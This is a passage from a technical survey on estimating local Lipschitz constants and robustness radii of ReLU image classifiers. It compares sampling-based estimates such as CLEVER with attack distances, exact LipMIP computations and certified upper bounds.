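The one-dimensional example from the first section shows how large the effect is. Place the same function along the first of d coordinates, with x₀ at the origin and a Euclidean ball of radius 1:

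g(x) = 1 − 0.1x₁ − 9 max(0, x₁ − 0.2).

The other coordinates have no effect, and a ReLU network with three hidden units can compute this function. The minimum adversarial distortion is still 0.308, and the function is steep only in the slice of the ball where x₁ exceeds 0.2.

A short argument limits the size of this slice. Let c be the point with first coordinate 0.2 and all others zero. For any x in the slice,

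‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 0.4x₁ + 0.04 ≤ 1 − 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.96.

The slice therefore fits inside a ball of radius √0.96, whose share of the volume is 0.96^(d/2). For d = 3,072, this is about 6 × 10⁻²⁸. The exact share is smaller still:

| Input coordinates | Share of the ball on the steep part | Chance that any of 512,000 points hits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Practically 100% |
| 100 | 2% | Practically 100% |
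| 784 (MNIST) | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.4% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ | 10⁻²³ |

For the CIFAR-10 dimension, every sampled gradient has norm 0.1, so the reported safe radius is 1, as in the one-dimensional example when every sample missed the steep part. A careful user would notice that all 500 batch maxima are identical and suspect a problem. But a slight ripple in the margin along the other coordinates would make the maxima vary somewhat, and the fitted curve would still describe only the gentle part of the function.

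An attacker can use the gradient to find the nearest adversarial example. The gradient at x₀ is −0.1 in the first coordinate and zero in all others, so the steepest downhill direction leads straight to that example, and one step of length 0.31 makes the margin negative. Random sampling fails here because it doesn't use the gradient. Gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are uninformative although its decisions are easy to change, plays no part in this failure, since the gradient at x₀ gives exactly the right direction.

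Random samples would almost certainly miss the steep parts even if there were many cliffs. If the classifier had a cliff like this in both directions along each of the 3,072 coordinates, the steep parts together would fill at most 6,144 times the share in the table, or about 10⁻²⁵ of the ball.

Sampling the slopes between pairs of points has an even harder worst case. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, a 2019 paper on learned controllers, considers a function that reaches its steepest slope at only one point. A pair of samples can reveal that slope only if one lands in each of two narrow cones that meet at that point. The volume of a cone with length η and half-angle θ is proportional to (tan θ)^(d−1)·ηᵈ, so in 3,072 dimensions, halving the length divides the volume by about 10⁹²⁵.

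These are worst cases, and some networks are much easier to sample. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) studies untrained networks with random weights. When p is at least 2, the gradient norm at a single fixed input matches the paper's upper bound on the Lipschitz constant over the whole input space, up to a logarithmic factor, so one sample gives nearly as good an estimate as many. The result does not cover trained networks, which can be steep near their decision boundaries and flat elsewhere.

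### What the fitted limit can mean for a ReLU network

CLEVER fits a curve to the sampled maxima, which might in principle make up for missed regions, but the extreme-value theorem does not support this for ReLU networks. As the previous section explained, their gradient norms take only finitely many values, so the maximum of ever larger batches settles on a single value, and the theorem excludes that case.

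A fit to a finite number of samples can still be useful in two ways. First, it gives a safe radius, though perhaps a smaller one than necessary, when some samples reach the steepest pieces. A reverse Weibull distribution gives zero probability to values above its upper limit, so a maximum-likelihood fit cannot place the limit below any observed maximum. Suppose that the steepest pieces fill 10⁻⁵ of the ball. About five of the 500 batch maxima will then equal the true constant L, and the fitted limit will be at least L. If the pieces fill only 10⁻⁷ of the ball, there is a 95% chance that no batch maximum equals L, and the fitted limit may then be too low.

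The second use is to forecast the result of drawing more samples. If the maximum of a batch follows a reverse Weibull distribution with scale b and shape c, the maximum of a batch m times as large follows the same distribution with its scale changed to b·m^(−1/c). The previous section compared two such distributions, A and B, which are nearly indistinguishable with 500 maxima but have upper limits of 7 and 15. For batches a thousand times larger, their median maxima are still close, at 6.0 under A and 6.4 under B. Drawing the extra points would test these forecasts but not the upper limit, which is the part of the fit that CLEVER uses. Forecasting also requires a weaker assumption about a ReLU network, because the staircase of gradient norms only has to look smooth over the range that the larger batches would reach.

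### Adaptive sampling

Directed search uses the results so far to choose where to look next. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, treat the search for the steepest slope as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the whole input region as a single cell.
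2. Give each cell a score, the largest Jacobian norm seen there plus c · s · √(ln(t + 1)/n). Here t counts the iterations so far, n counts the points drawn in the cell, s measures the spread of their norms, and c controls how much the search explores. A cell with ten or fewer points gets an infinite score.
3. Draw a random point from the cell with the highest score, and compute the Jacobian norm there.
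4. At exponentially spaced times, cut the highest-scoring cell in half across its longest side.
5. When the budget runs out, return the largest norm seen anywhere.

The added term is an upper-confidence bound. It favours cells with few points or widely varying norms, where a larger value might still be found. Nazarov and colleagues show that the estimate converges to the true constant as the number of points grows without limit, because the algorithm never stops sampling any part of the region.

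On small synthetic problems, with 60,000 points per run, the adaptive method came closer to the true constant than uniform sampling did. Dividing the region into equal cells in advance made little difference. Nazarov and colleagues then trained networks to distinguish the MNIST digits 1 and 7. They compared the samplers with LipMIP, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis, and with LipSDP, which computes a certified upper bound.

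| Hidden layers | Points | Exact constant | Uniform sampling | Adaptive sampling | LipSDP upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 5,000 | 77.09 | 77.08 | 77.08 | 100.8 |
| 8, 8 | 10,000 | 79.25 | 79.02 | 79.02 | 104.7 |
| 20, 20 | 150,000 | 349.7 | 277.2 | 290.1 | 479.5 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 100,000 | Unknown | 89.87 | 89.87 | 126.0 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 100,000 | Unknown | 94.15 | 94.15 | 429.1 |

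On the two smallest networks, both samplers came within 0.3% of the exact constant. With two layers of 20 units, uniform sampling underestimated the constant by 20.7% and adaptive sampling by 17.0%. Using these estimates in the robustness theorem would overstate the radius by 26% and 21%, unless the cap applied. Each estimate is the best of five runs, so these errors understate those of a typical run.

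The adaptive method also took 45 seconds on that network, while uniform sampling took 12 and could have drawn nearly four times as many points in 45 seconds. LipMIP found the exact answer in 6 seconds. Adaptive sampling is therefore hard to justify on this network, the only one in the table where it gave a clearly better estimate.

For the deepest network, Nazarov and colleagues attribute the gap between the sampled estimate of 94 and the LipSDP bound of 429 to the bound being very loose. They may be right, but the same gap would appear if the samplers had missed the steepest pieces. The agreement between the two samplers is only weak evidence that they found those pieces, since both mostly draw random points from a region with 784 coordinates. The true constant could lie anywhere between 94 and 429.

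The schedule for cutting cells helps explain the small gains. In the synthetic tests, the algorithm made a cut after iterations 2, 4, 8 and so on. If it used the same schedule in the MNIST tests, it made only 17 cuts in 150,000 iterations and left at least 767 of the 784 coordinates undivided. In the cliff example, the scores would give no guidance, because every sampled norm is 0.1 and so the spread s is zero in every cell.

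Nazarov and colleagues obtained better results with sampling on untrained networks with layers of 64 units. Estimates from 50,000 samples tracked the exact constants wherever LipMIP could compute them. This agreement fits the theory of random networks, in which the slope at a typical input is already close to the maximum. Within 60 seconds, sampling handled 11 hidden layers, compared with nine for LipSDP and three for LipMIP.

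### Moving samples towards a failure

Another approach is to search for wrong decisions instead of steep slopes. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimate the probability that a random change of limited size alters the classifier's decision. They point out that such failures are often so rare that plain random sampling would need an impractical number of points.

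Their solution, adaptive multilevel splitting, breaks a very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It draws random points and keeps the fraction ρ with the lowest margins. It then copies the survivors to restore the original number and moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that raises the margin above the current cut-off. Repeating this lowers the margins until some points cross the decision boundary. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by about ρ.

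In the cliff example with 3,072 coordinates, a random point in the ball changes the decision with probability about 10⁻⁶⁸. Direct sampling would therefore need about 10⁶⁸ points, whereas the method with ρ = 0.1 would need about 68 rounds, which is feasible. The method depends on the gentle slope before the cliff, because if the margin were exactly constant until x₁ = 0.2, all the initial points would tie and there would be no basis for choosing which ones to keep.

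Webb and colleagues also stop the search and report a probability of zero once the estimate falls below a preset threshold. That suits their purpose, because they want to know how common failures are, and they argue that the minimum adversarial distortion gives little information about this. The failure probability also gives little information about the minimum distortion. A probability of 10⁻⁶⁸ is negligible for random changes, yet the nearest adversarial example in this case is only 0.308 away.

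### Following the gradient to larger output changes

The obvious way to find a steep slope is to start somewhere and move in the direction that increases the gradient norm. This fails for ReLU networks, where the gradient is constant within each linear piece and its norm therefore has a derivative of zero. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, avoid the problem by maximizing a ratio of finite changes. For each test image x, they search for the altered image x′ with the largest

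‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞,

where f is the vector of logits and x′ stays within an ℓ∞ distance ε of x. The search takes ten gradient steps of size ε/5, much like PGD, and the reported figure is the average over test images.

This ratio always compares the original image, x₀, with another point in the ball, while the local Lipschitz constant covers every pair of points, so the ratio's true maximum can be smaller. This helps when proving robustness, because the safe-radius proof only requires a bound on how fast the margin falls from x₀. In the one-dimensional example with R = 1, the steepest slope is 9.1, but the margin falls from its starting value at an average rate of at most 7.3. Dividing the margin by 7.3 instead of 9.1 raises the safe radius from 0.11 to 0.14.

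A search of this kind would also do far better than random sampling on the cliff. Suppose it maximizes the change in the margin relative to Euclidean distance, starting from a random point in the ball. If the starting point has a positive first coordinate, the gradient leads towards the cliff, and a step or two of length 0.2 reaches it. If the first coordinate is negative, the search moves the opposite way and never finds a slope above 0.1. One start succeeds about half the time, so ten independent starts have about a 99.9% chance of finding the cliff, whereas 512,000 random points had a 10⁻²³ chance.

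Yang and colleagues used their measure to compare training methods. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), they obtained results including these:

| Training | Estimated constant | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Locally linear regularization | 94.7 | 91.4% | 22.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 80.7% | 21.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 85.0% | 43.7% |
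| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on original and altered images, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The most robust networks have small constants, but the constant does not determine robustness. The networks trained with the gradient penalty and with the weaker version of TRADES have almost the same constant, yet one is twice as accurate under attack as the other. On a subset of ImageNet, the weaker TRADES network has a larger constant than the gradient penalty network (2,145 versus 887) but is more accurate under attack (79.9% versus 62.1%).

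Yang and colleagues do not report the margins alongside the constants, so such mismatches are to be expected. Their main attack also used the same number and size of steps as their search for steep slopes. If this kind of search failed on a network, the network would therefore appear both smooth and robust. However, they repeated the comparison with a stronger attack and reached similar conclusions about robustness.

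*RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of networks trained to resist attacks, found a clear relationship between local Lipschitz constants and accuracy under attack across a larger collection of networks. This supports using these constants to compare networks, but it does not establish how far any one image can be altered without changing its classification.

### Slopes at attacked inputs

Khromov and Singh used attacks to look for points where a classifier is steeper than it is at the data points. They ran 1,000 steps of PGD on each training image for six convolutional networks of different widths, all trained on CIFAR-10, keeping each attacked image within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from the original. They then compared the largest Jacobian norm at the attacked images with the largest at the originals.

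| Network width | Largest norm, original images | Largest norm, attacked images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148.3 | 139.5 | −5.9% |
| 7 | 633.7 | 658.0 | +3.8% |
| 10 | 756.4 | 739.0 | −2.3% |
| 20 | 172.2 | 173.1 | +0.5% |
| 30 | 123.6 | 129.1 | +4.5% |
| 40 | 106.4 | 102.1 | −4.0% |

The maximum rose in three networks and fell in the other three. Khromov and Singh conclude that attacked inputs improve the lower bound too little to justify the extra computation. They also measured the ratio of output change to input change between each image and its attacked version. In every network, the largest ratio was 80% to 83% of the largest norm at the original images, so the output changed almost as fast over a whole attack path as at the steepest data point.

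This is reasonable evidence that these networks have no extreme cliffs along the paths that PGD follows. It is weaker evidence about the ball as a whole, because PGD searches for high loss, and the loss need not be highest where the output changes fastest. The comparison also uses only the maximum over the entire training set. The slope near an ordinary image could increase tenfold without changing that maximum, as long as the slope near some other image was still larger. Such an increase would matter a great deal for the ordinary image's safe radius.

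### Why every search gives only a lower bound

Each of these searches returns a slope that the network actually has, either at a point or between two points, so the Lipschitz constant is at least that large. As with random samples, the region may contain steeper slopes elsewhere.

Any search, even an adaptive one, can return the same answer for two networks whose Lipschitz constants differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose a search runs on one network, and consider a tiny ball that contains none of the inputs it evaluates. ReLU units can add a spike to the network's output that is zero outside the ball and as steep as desired inside it. If the search runs on the modified network with the same random numbers, it gets the same value at the first input, so it chooses the same second input, and so on until it returns the same answer.

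Statistical confidence levels do not remove the difficulty. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* suggests that lowering the confidence level of a lower bound makes it more likely to exceed the true constant, so that it acts as a rough upper bound. But that paper deals with noisy measurements, which leave the slopes at the sampled points uncertain. A trained classifier normally gives exact outputs, so there is no such uncertainty to adjust for, and all the uncertainty is about inputs that nobody evaluated.

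An upper bound has to come from the network's weights, by reasoning about all the inputs in a region at once. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) develop such bounds in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* and note that estimates from automatic differentiation are useful in practice but are not strict upper bounds. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) proves a robust radius that depends on the local Lipschitz constant, then estimates the constant with a PGD-like search applied to probabilities instead of logits. The theorem holds for the true constant, but a radius computed from the search result may be too large because the search can underestimate the constant.

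Directed search can still expose errors in a CLEVER score. If it finds a gradient norm inside the ball that exceeds CLEVER's fitted limit, that limit is too low. The score is then also larger than the theorem supports, unless it would be capped at the same value even with the larger norm. In the cliff example, a single gradient computed just past x₁ = 0.2 has norm 9.1, so the estimate of 0.1 from 512,000 random points is too low.

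## How the estimates compare with adversarial examples found by attacks

An estimated safe radius is wrong if an attack finds an adversarial example inside it, but a failed attack does not show that the estimate is correct. To refute a targeted score, the classifier must also assign the example to the score's target class. Goodfellow points out that uninformative gradients can cause attacks and scores to fail together.

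A refutation also gives a minimum size for the error in the slope. Suppose that an attack succeeds at distance d inside the ball. The margin has then fallen from g(x₀) to zero or below over that distance, so the steepest slope L is at least g(x₀)/d. The score is at most g(x₀)/â, where â is the fitted limit. Hence

L/â ≥ score/d.

With a score of 0.5 and an attack distance of 0.3, the true slope is at least 1.67 times the estimate.

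### Eleven networks and two attacks

Weng and colleagues ran this test on 11 networks. For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used a network with one hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two defended versions of the convolutional network. One defence was defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the probabilities that an earlier network produced. The other replaced ReLU with bounded ReLU, min(max(0, z), 1). The three ImageNet networks were Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and MobileNet.

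The stronger attack in the ℓ₂ norm was the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW). To reach a target class t, it looks for the change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(largest other logit − logit of t, 0).

The second term is zero once the target class scores highest, and a search over c balances keeping the change small against reaching the target class. CW ran for 1,000 iterations, or 2,000 on MNIST. The other attack, I-FGSM, repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, much like PGD. Weng and colleagues tried eight sizes for it, from 0.01 to 1, and kept the best result for each image.

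Both attacks succeeded on every correctly classified image for all three kinds of target (the least likely class, a random class and the second most likely class), so each score could be compared with an upper bound on the minimum distortion.

### Image by image on ImageNet

For the ImageNet networks, Weng and colleagues counted the images whose score exceeded the attack distance. With CW and the ℓ₂ norm, the shares were:

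| Network | Least likely target | Random target | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |

On MobileNet and ResNet-50, at least 96% of the scores passed the test for every target. On Inception-v3, between 15% and 25% failed, though Weng and colleagues note that the score and the attack distance differed only slightly in those cases. A small difference is tolerable if the score is meant as a rough distance, but a radius that is slightly too large is still not safe.

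No score exceeded the attack distance in the ℓ∞ norm, or in the ℓ₂ norm when the attack was I-FGSM. These tests were much easier to pass. The smallest size I-FGSM tried was 0.01, and its average ℓ∞ distance for the strongest rival was 0.010 or 0.011 on all three networks, so it probably succeeded at that size on nearly every image. CW reached an average of 0.006 on MobileNet for the same target, even though it minimizes a different norm. The ℓ∞ scores averaged 0.001 to 0.003, and most could have been several times larger without exceeding the I-FGSM distance. In ℓ₂, I-FGSM's average distances were roughly three to nine times those of CW.

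### Average scores above average attack distances

For the smaller networks, Weng and colleagues reported averages. If every score were below the attack distance for its image, the average score would be below the average distance too, so an average score above the average distance proves that some individual scores are wrong. An average score below the average CW distance, as on Inception-v3 for all three targets, doesn't prove that every individual score is right.

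In the ℓ₂ norm, the average score was below the average CW distance in 28 of 33 combinations of network and target. Two of the five exceptions were networks with one hidden layer attacked towards the strongest rival. For the MNIST network, the average score was 1.383 and the average attack distance was 1.128. For the CIFAR-10 network, the average score was 0.599 and the average attack distance was 0.262.

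The averages also limit how rare the failures can be. Scores are capped at 5, so each image's excess is at most 5. The average excess on CIFAR-10 was 0.337, so at least 0.337/5, or about 7%, of the scores must have been too large. The true share is probably much higher, since few scores are likely to have been near the cap.

The CIFAR-10 network's average score was almost the same for all three targets, between 0.597 and 0.620, even though the attack had to move the image about four times as far to reach the least likely class (1.123) as to reach the strongest rival (0.262). The strongest rival has the smallest margin, so its score should be lower unless the estimated slope falls in about the same proportion.

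The untargeted scores did better, with averages below those of both attacks in both norms on all eight MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. For the same CIFAR-10 network, the untargeted score averaged 0.219 and the CW distance 0.253. But an untargeted score is the smallest of nine targeted ones, so it can be conservative even when the score for one of the classes is an overestimate. Suppose the nearest adversarial example belongs to class A at distance 0.3, and the scores are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. The untargeted score is then 0.2, which is below the true distance of 0.3, even though the score for A is too high.

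The pair-slope method of Wood and Zhang failed the attack test for every kind of target, not just the random one discussed earlier. Before the cap, its average ℓ₂ radius on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks was 2.3 to 22 times the average CW distance. The largest average radius was 52.058, where the average CW distance was 2.349. In ℓ∞ the average radius reached 5.327, although no pixel can change by more than 1.

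### The bounded-ReLU network

The other three exceptions all came from the MNIST network with bounded ReLU. Comparing it with the undefended convolutional network shows how differently the score and the attack responded to the defence:

| Target | Score, ReLU | Score, bounded ReLU | CW distance, ReLU | CW distance, bounded ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 1.257 | 3.312 | 2.377 | 2.349 |
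| Random | 1.227 | 2.565 | 2.005 | 1.923 |
| Strongest rival | 0.987 | 1.583 | 1.504 | 1.404 |

The average score rose by between 60% and 163%, while the attack distance fell by between 1% and 7%. By the same reasoning as before, at least 19% of the scores for the least likely class were too large.

The attack distances do not support Weng and colleagues' view that the higher scores are evidence that the defence made the network more resilient, and neither does an independent test. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, built their own networks with bounded ReLU and attacked 1,000 test images towards random classes. Every attack succeeded, and the average distance rose from 2.04 to 2.14 on MNIST and from 0.56 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10. The defence changed the attack distance by a few per cent, up or down, but more than doubled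 the average MNIST score for the same kind of target.

A likely cause is the flat part of the bounded ReLU above 1. Random points far from the image may push many units into this part, where they contribute nothing to the gradient. An attack that starts at the image can stay where the units still contribute. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on this network, though the network's relatively poor fit and unstable score, described earlier, also suggested a problem.

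For the other defences, changes in the score agreed better with changes in the CW distance. Distillation raised the score and the CW distance on both data sets, for all three targets. On CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU lowered both.

### Errors that offset each other

Most scores passed the test, but a score can pass even when the slope behind it is underestimated, because two errors can offset each other. An underestimated slope makes the radius too large, while the guarantee is calculated as if the margin fell at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary, which makes the radius too small.

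Let D be the minimum adversarial distortion, d the attack distance, and s = g(x₀)/D the average rate at which the margin falls on the way to the nearest adversarial example. When the cap does not apply,

score/d = (s/L) · (L/â) · (D/d).

The ratio s/L, which reflects the slack in the guarantee, is at most 1 if the nearest adversarial example lies inside the ball. D/d is less than 1 when the attack is weak. The product can then exceed 1 only if L/â, the error in the slope, is large enough to outweigh the other two factors.

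In the one-dimensional example from the first section, estimating the slope as 4 instead of the correct 9.1 would raise the score from 0.11 to 0.25. This worse slope estimate gives a score much closer to the true distance of 0.308, and no attack could refute that score because it is still below that distance.

A score just below the attack distance is therefore poor evidence that the slope is accurate, and may even be a reason to doubt it. On Inception-v3, the average score was 78% to 83% of the average CW distance. If the slope estimates were correct, the margin would have to fall at roughly 80% of the steepest rate anywhere in a ball of radius 5 on the way to the boundary, and that ball is about eight times as wide as the attack distance for a random target. It seems more likely that the sampled slopes were too low and that the slack offset most of the error. This would also explain why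 so many individual scores on this network exceeded the attack distance.

Weng and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the size of the gap. They took a small gap as a sign that CW is close to optimal, and suggested that a large one may mean a better attack exists. But a large gap can also come from the slack. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) allows a check on two MNIST networks small enough for a verification program to find the exact minimum distortion. The figures are ℓ∞ averages over 100 images with random targets:

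| Hidden units per layer: 20 | CLEVER score | Exact minimum | CW distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| Three-layer network | 0.0385 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |

The score was about 45% below the exact minimum on both networks, while the attack's result was 4% above it on one and 19% on the other. Most of the gap between the score and the attack's result therefore came from the score being too low.

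### Ranking networks by their scores

The scores may not rank networks correctly, because their errors as distances can differ from one network to the next, as Bounded ReLU shows. The ImageNet networks show the same problem on a smaller scale. For random targets, CW needed the largest average change on ResNet-50 (0.647), then MobileNet (0.603), then Inception-v3 (0.595). The scores put the three in the opposite order, at 0.299, 0.439 and 0.466 respectively. The attack distances are close together, so their order may not mean much, but ResNet-50 also had the lowest score for the other two targets and never had the smallest attack distance.

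*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks, using up to 1,000 images for the attacks and 100 for CLEVER. More accurate networks tended to have both smaller attack distances and lower CLEVER scores. Su and colleagues fitted a line for each measure against the logarithm of the error rate, using six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. Between AlexNet, the least accurate of the six, and NASNet, the most accurate, the fitted ℓ₂ attack distance falls by a factor of at least four, while the fitted score only about halves. Differences in the score can therefore greatly understate differences in attack distance, even when both measures change in the same direction.

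Recent studies that use the name CLEVER add less to this comparison than the name suggests. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four CIFAR-10 networks using a quantity they call CLEVER. Their appendix describes this quantity as an approximate gradient norm, so larger values mean less robustness. The norm is not divided by the margin.

| Network | "CLEVER" (gradient norm) | CW success rate | PGD success rate |
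|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.93 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.99 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.35 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG-16 | 1.11 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

VGG-16 is the most robust network in all three columns, but the order of the other networks differs between columns. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for no relationship) between the gradient norm and the success rate is 0.8 for CW and 0.4 for PGD. With four networks, a random ordering would reach 0.8 or more one time in six.

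Other recent work departs further from the original score. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses the name CLEVER for an average distance in feature space. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) adapts the second-order score to predict how much computation attacks will need, and explicitly does not offer the adapted score as a certified radius. None of these studies ranks a large collection of networks by both the original score and AutoAttack.

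Rankings of networks by their accuracy under attack are not a perfectly stable standard for the estimates to match. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) ranked 17 CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, once on real test images and once on generated ones, and the two rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.73. Changing the attack can alter the ranking as much. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), the correlation between rankings under AutoAttack and another attack protocol was 0.64, partly because AutoAttack reduced nearly all the networks to very low accuracy.

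## How the estimates compare with exact and certified constants

For small ReLU networks, researchers can compute the local Lipschitz constant L exactly and so measure the error of each estimate without relying on attacks. For larger networks, they can still bound L from below with the largest slope found by sampling and from above with a certified bound.

### The exact constant as an integer program

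LipMIP, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis, takes a ReLU network with a single output, such as the margin, and finds the largest dual norm of its gradient over a bounded region with flat sides, such as an ℓ∞ ball. The gradient depends on the input only through which hidden units are on (have a positive input), because backpropagation multiplies the derivative by 1 at each unit that is on and by 0 at each that is off.

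A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. LipMIP gives each hidden unit a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose that the unit's input z lies between l and u throughout the region, with l negative and u positive. Two inequalities then tie a to z:

l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a.

If a is 1, z must lie between 0 and u. If a is 0, z must lie between l and 0. The unit's output y is the product z·a, which is not linear, but four linear inequalities define it exactly because a can only be 0 or 1:

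l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a and z − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a is 1, the second pair forces y = z, and if a is 0, the first pair forces y = 0. The whole calculation has four parts:

1. The forward pass uses these inequalities, layer by layer, to connect every a to the network's input.
2. The backward pass multiplies each derivative by the same a, using the same four inequalities with limits on the derivative in place of l and u.
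3. For ℓ∞ changes, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t), the same encoding covers this step too.
4. A standard solver finds the input and the on-off pattern that make the norm largest.

For almost all settings of the weights, the solver's answer is exactly L. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, and a network with 60 hidden units has about 10¹⁸ on-off patterns. Solvers can usually rule out large groups of patterns at once. A solver that stops early still returns a valid upper bound.

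Earlier mixed-integer programs for checking robustness encode only the forward pass and can find the minimum adversarial distortion. For a network small enough for LipMIP, they are therefore a more direct way to study the decision at one input than the exact Lipschitz constant. The constant is more useful as a standard for checking the estimates used on larger networks.

### What no fast method can guarantee

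Jordan and Dimakis also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a rough estimate of L for every ReLU network. For the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms, no such algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of order d^(1−c), for any constant c above zero. Here d is the length of the network's description, which grows at least in proportion to the numbers of inputs and units, and polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of d. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard logic problem, 3SAT, takes exponential time in the worst case.

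The error factor that a fast method can guarantee must grow almost in proportion to the size of the network. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a fast estimator may still be accurate on the networks that people train. Evidence for that must come from comparisons with exact values or from a proof that uses some special property of those networks.

Like the Lipschitz constant, the minimum adversarial distortion is hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate this distortion in the ℓ₁ norm within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of units.

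### Slope errors and radius errors

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to check seven other methods on two kinds of network. The first kind distinguished the MNIST digits 1 and 7 and had three hidden layers of 20 units; the region was an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1. The second kind was trained on synthetic data and had ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units; the region was the unit cube.

An estimate with relative error e equals (1 + e)L, so using it in the robustness theorem multiplies the radius by 1/(1 + e), unless the cap applies. The table converts the average slope errors to radius errors this way. The radius errors are relative to the radius that the exact constant gives, which is usually smaller than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

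| Method | Type | MNIST: slope | MNIST: radius | Synthetic: slope | Synthetic: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Lower bound | −42% | 72% too large | −33% | 49% too large |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | 59% too large | +28% | 22% too small |
| LipLP | Upper bound | +39% | 28% too small | +362% | 78% too small |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound | +63% | 39% too small | +388% | 80% too small |
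| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114% | 53% too small | +39% | 28% too small |
| SeqLip | Estimate | +120% | 54% too small | +99% | 50% too small |
| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | +213% | 68% too small | +997% | 91% too small |

Underestimating the slope changes the radius more than overestimating it by the same percentage. A slope that is 37% too low makes the radius 59% too large, while a slope that is 37% too high makes it only 27% too small.

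On MNIST, CLEVER's curve fitting reduced the average error by only five percentage points compared with plain random sampling, and CLEVER took about 60 times as long (21 seconds versus 0.33). On the synthetic data, CLEVER's overestimate was nearly as large as random sampling's underestimate. A single correction factor could not fix both results, because one estimate is too low and the other too high.

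LipMIP took 69 seconds on average for the MNIST networks and 39 seconds for the synthetic ones, with standard deviations about as large as the averages. Jordan and Dimakis hope that future estimators can be shown to be accurate on small networks like these, so that users can extrapolate to larger ones. Such extrapolation may be unreliable, since CLEVER's error changed sign between two networks of similar size.

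### Errors that grow during training

Jordan and Dimakis also tracked the estimates while a network trained on a synthetic data set, and found that the errors grew relative to the true constant. An estimator that is accurate on an untrained network may therefore be much less accurate on the trained one, and changes in its estimates during training may be partly due to changes in its error.

They conclude that such estimates cannot support broad claims about how training affects the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh take a more favourable view and use the largest gradient norm at the data points to track changes during training. The two positions are compatible if the trend is much larger than the error, as with the 63-fold growth Khromov and Singh measured in one network. Small differences between training methods need a more accurate measurement.

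Penalizing large weights raised the exact constant compared with training without a penalty, although one might expect it to make a network less steep. Training on FGSM examples kept the constant lowest. These results come from a single experiment with one data set and one architecture, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

### Upper bounds from the units that can switch

Fast-Lip gives up exactness for speed. It obtains an upper bound on L in four steps:

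1. Compute limits l and u on every hidden unit's input over the ball.
2. Sort the units into those that are always on (l ≥ 0), those that are always off (u ≤ 0) and those that can switch.
3. Propagate limits on the derivatives through the network. A unit that is always on leaves a derivative unchanged, one that is always off blocks it, and one that can switch might do either, so the calculation allows for both.
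4. Take the largest absolute value that the limits allow for each entry of the gradient, and compute the dual norm.

The result is never too small, because it allows for every on-off pattern that can occur in the ball. It is often too large, because it also allows for patterns that cannot occur. Consider the margin function

g(x) = 1 − 9 max(0, x − 0.2) + 9 max(0, −x − 0.2)

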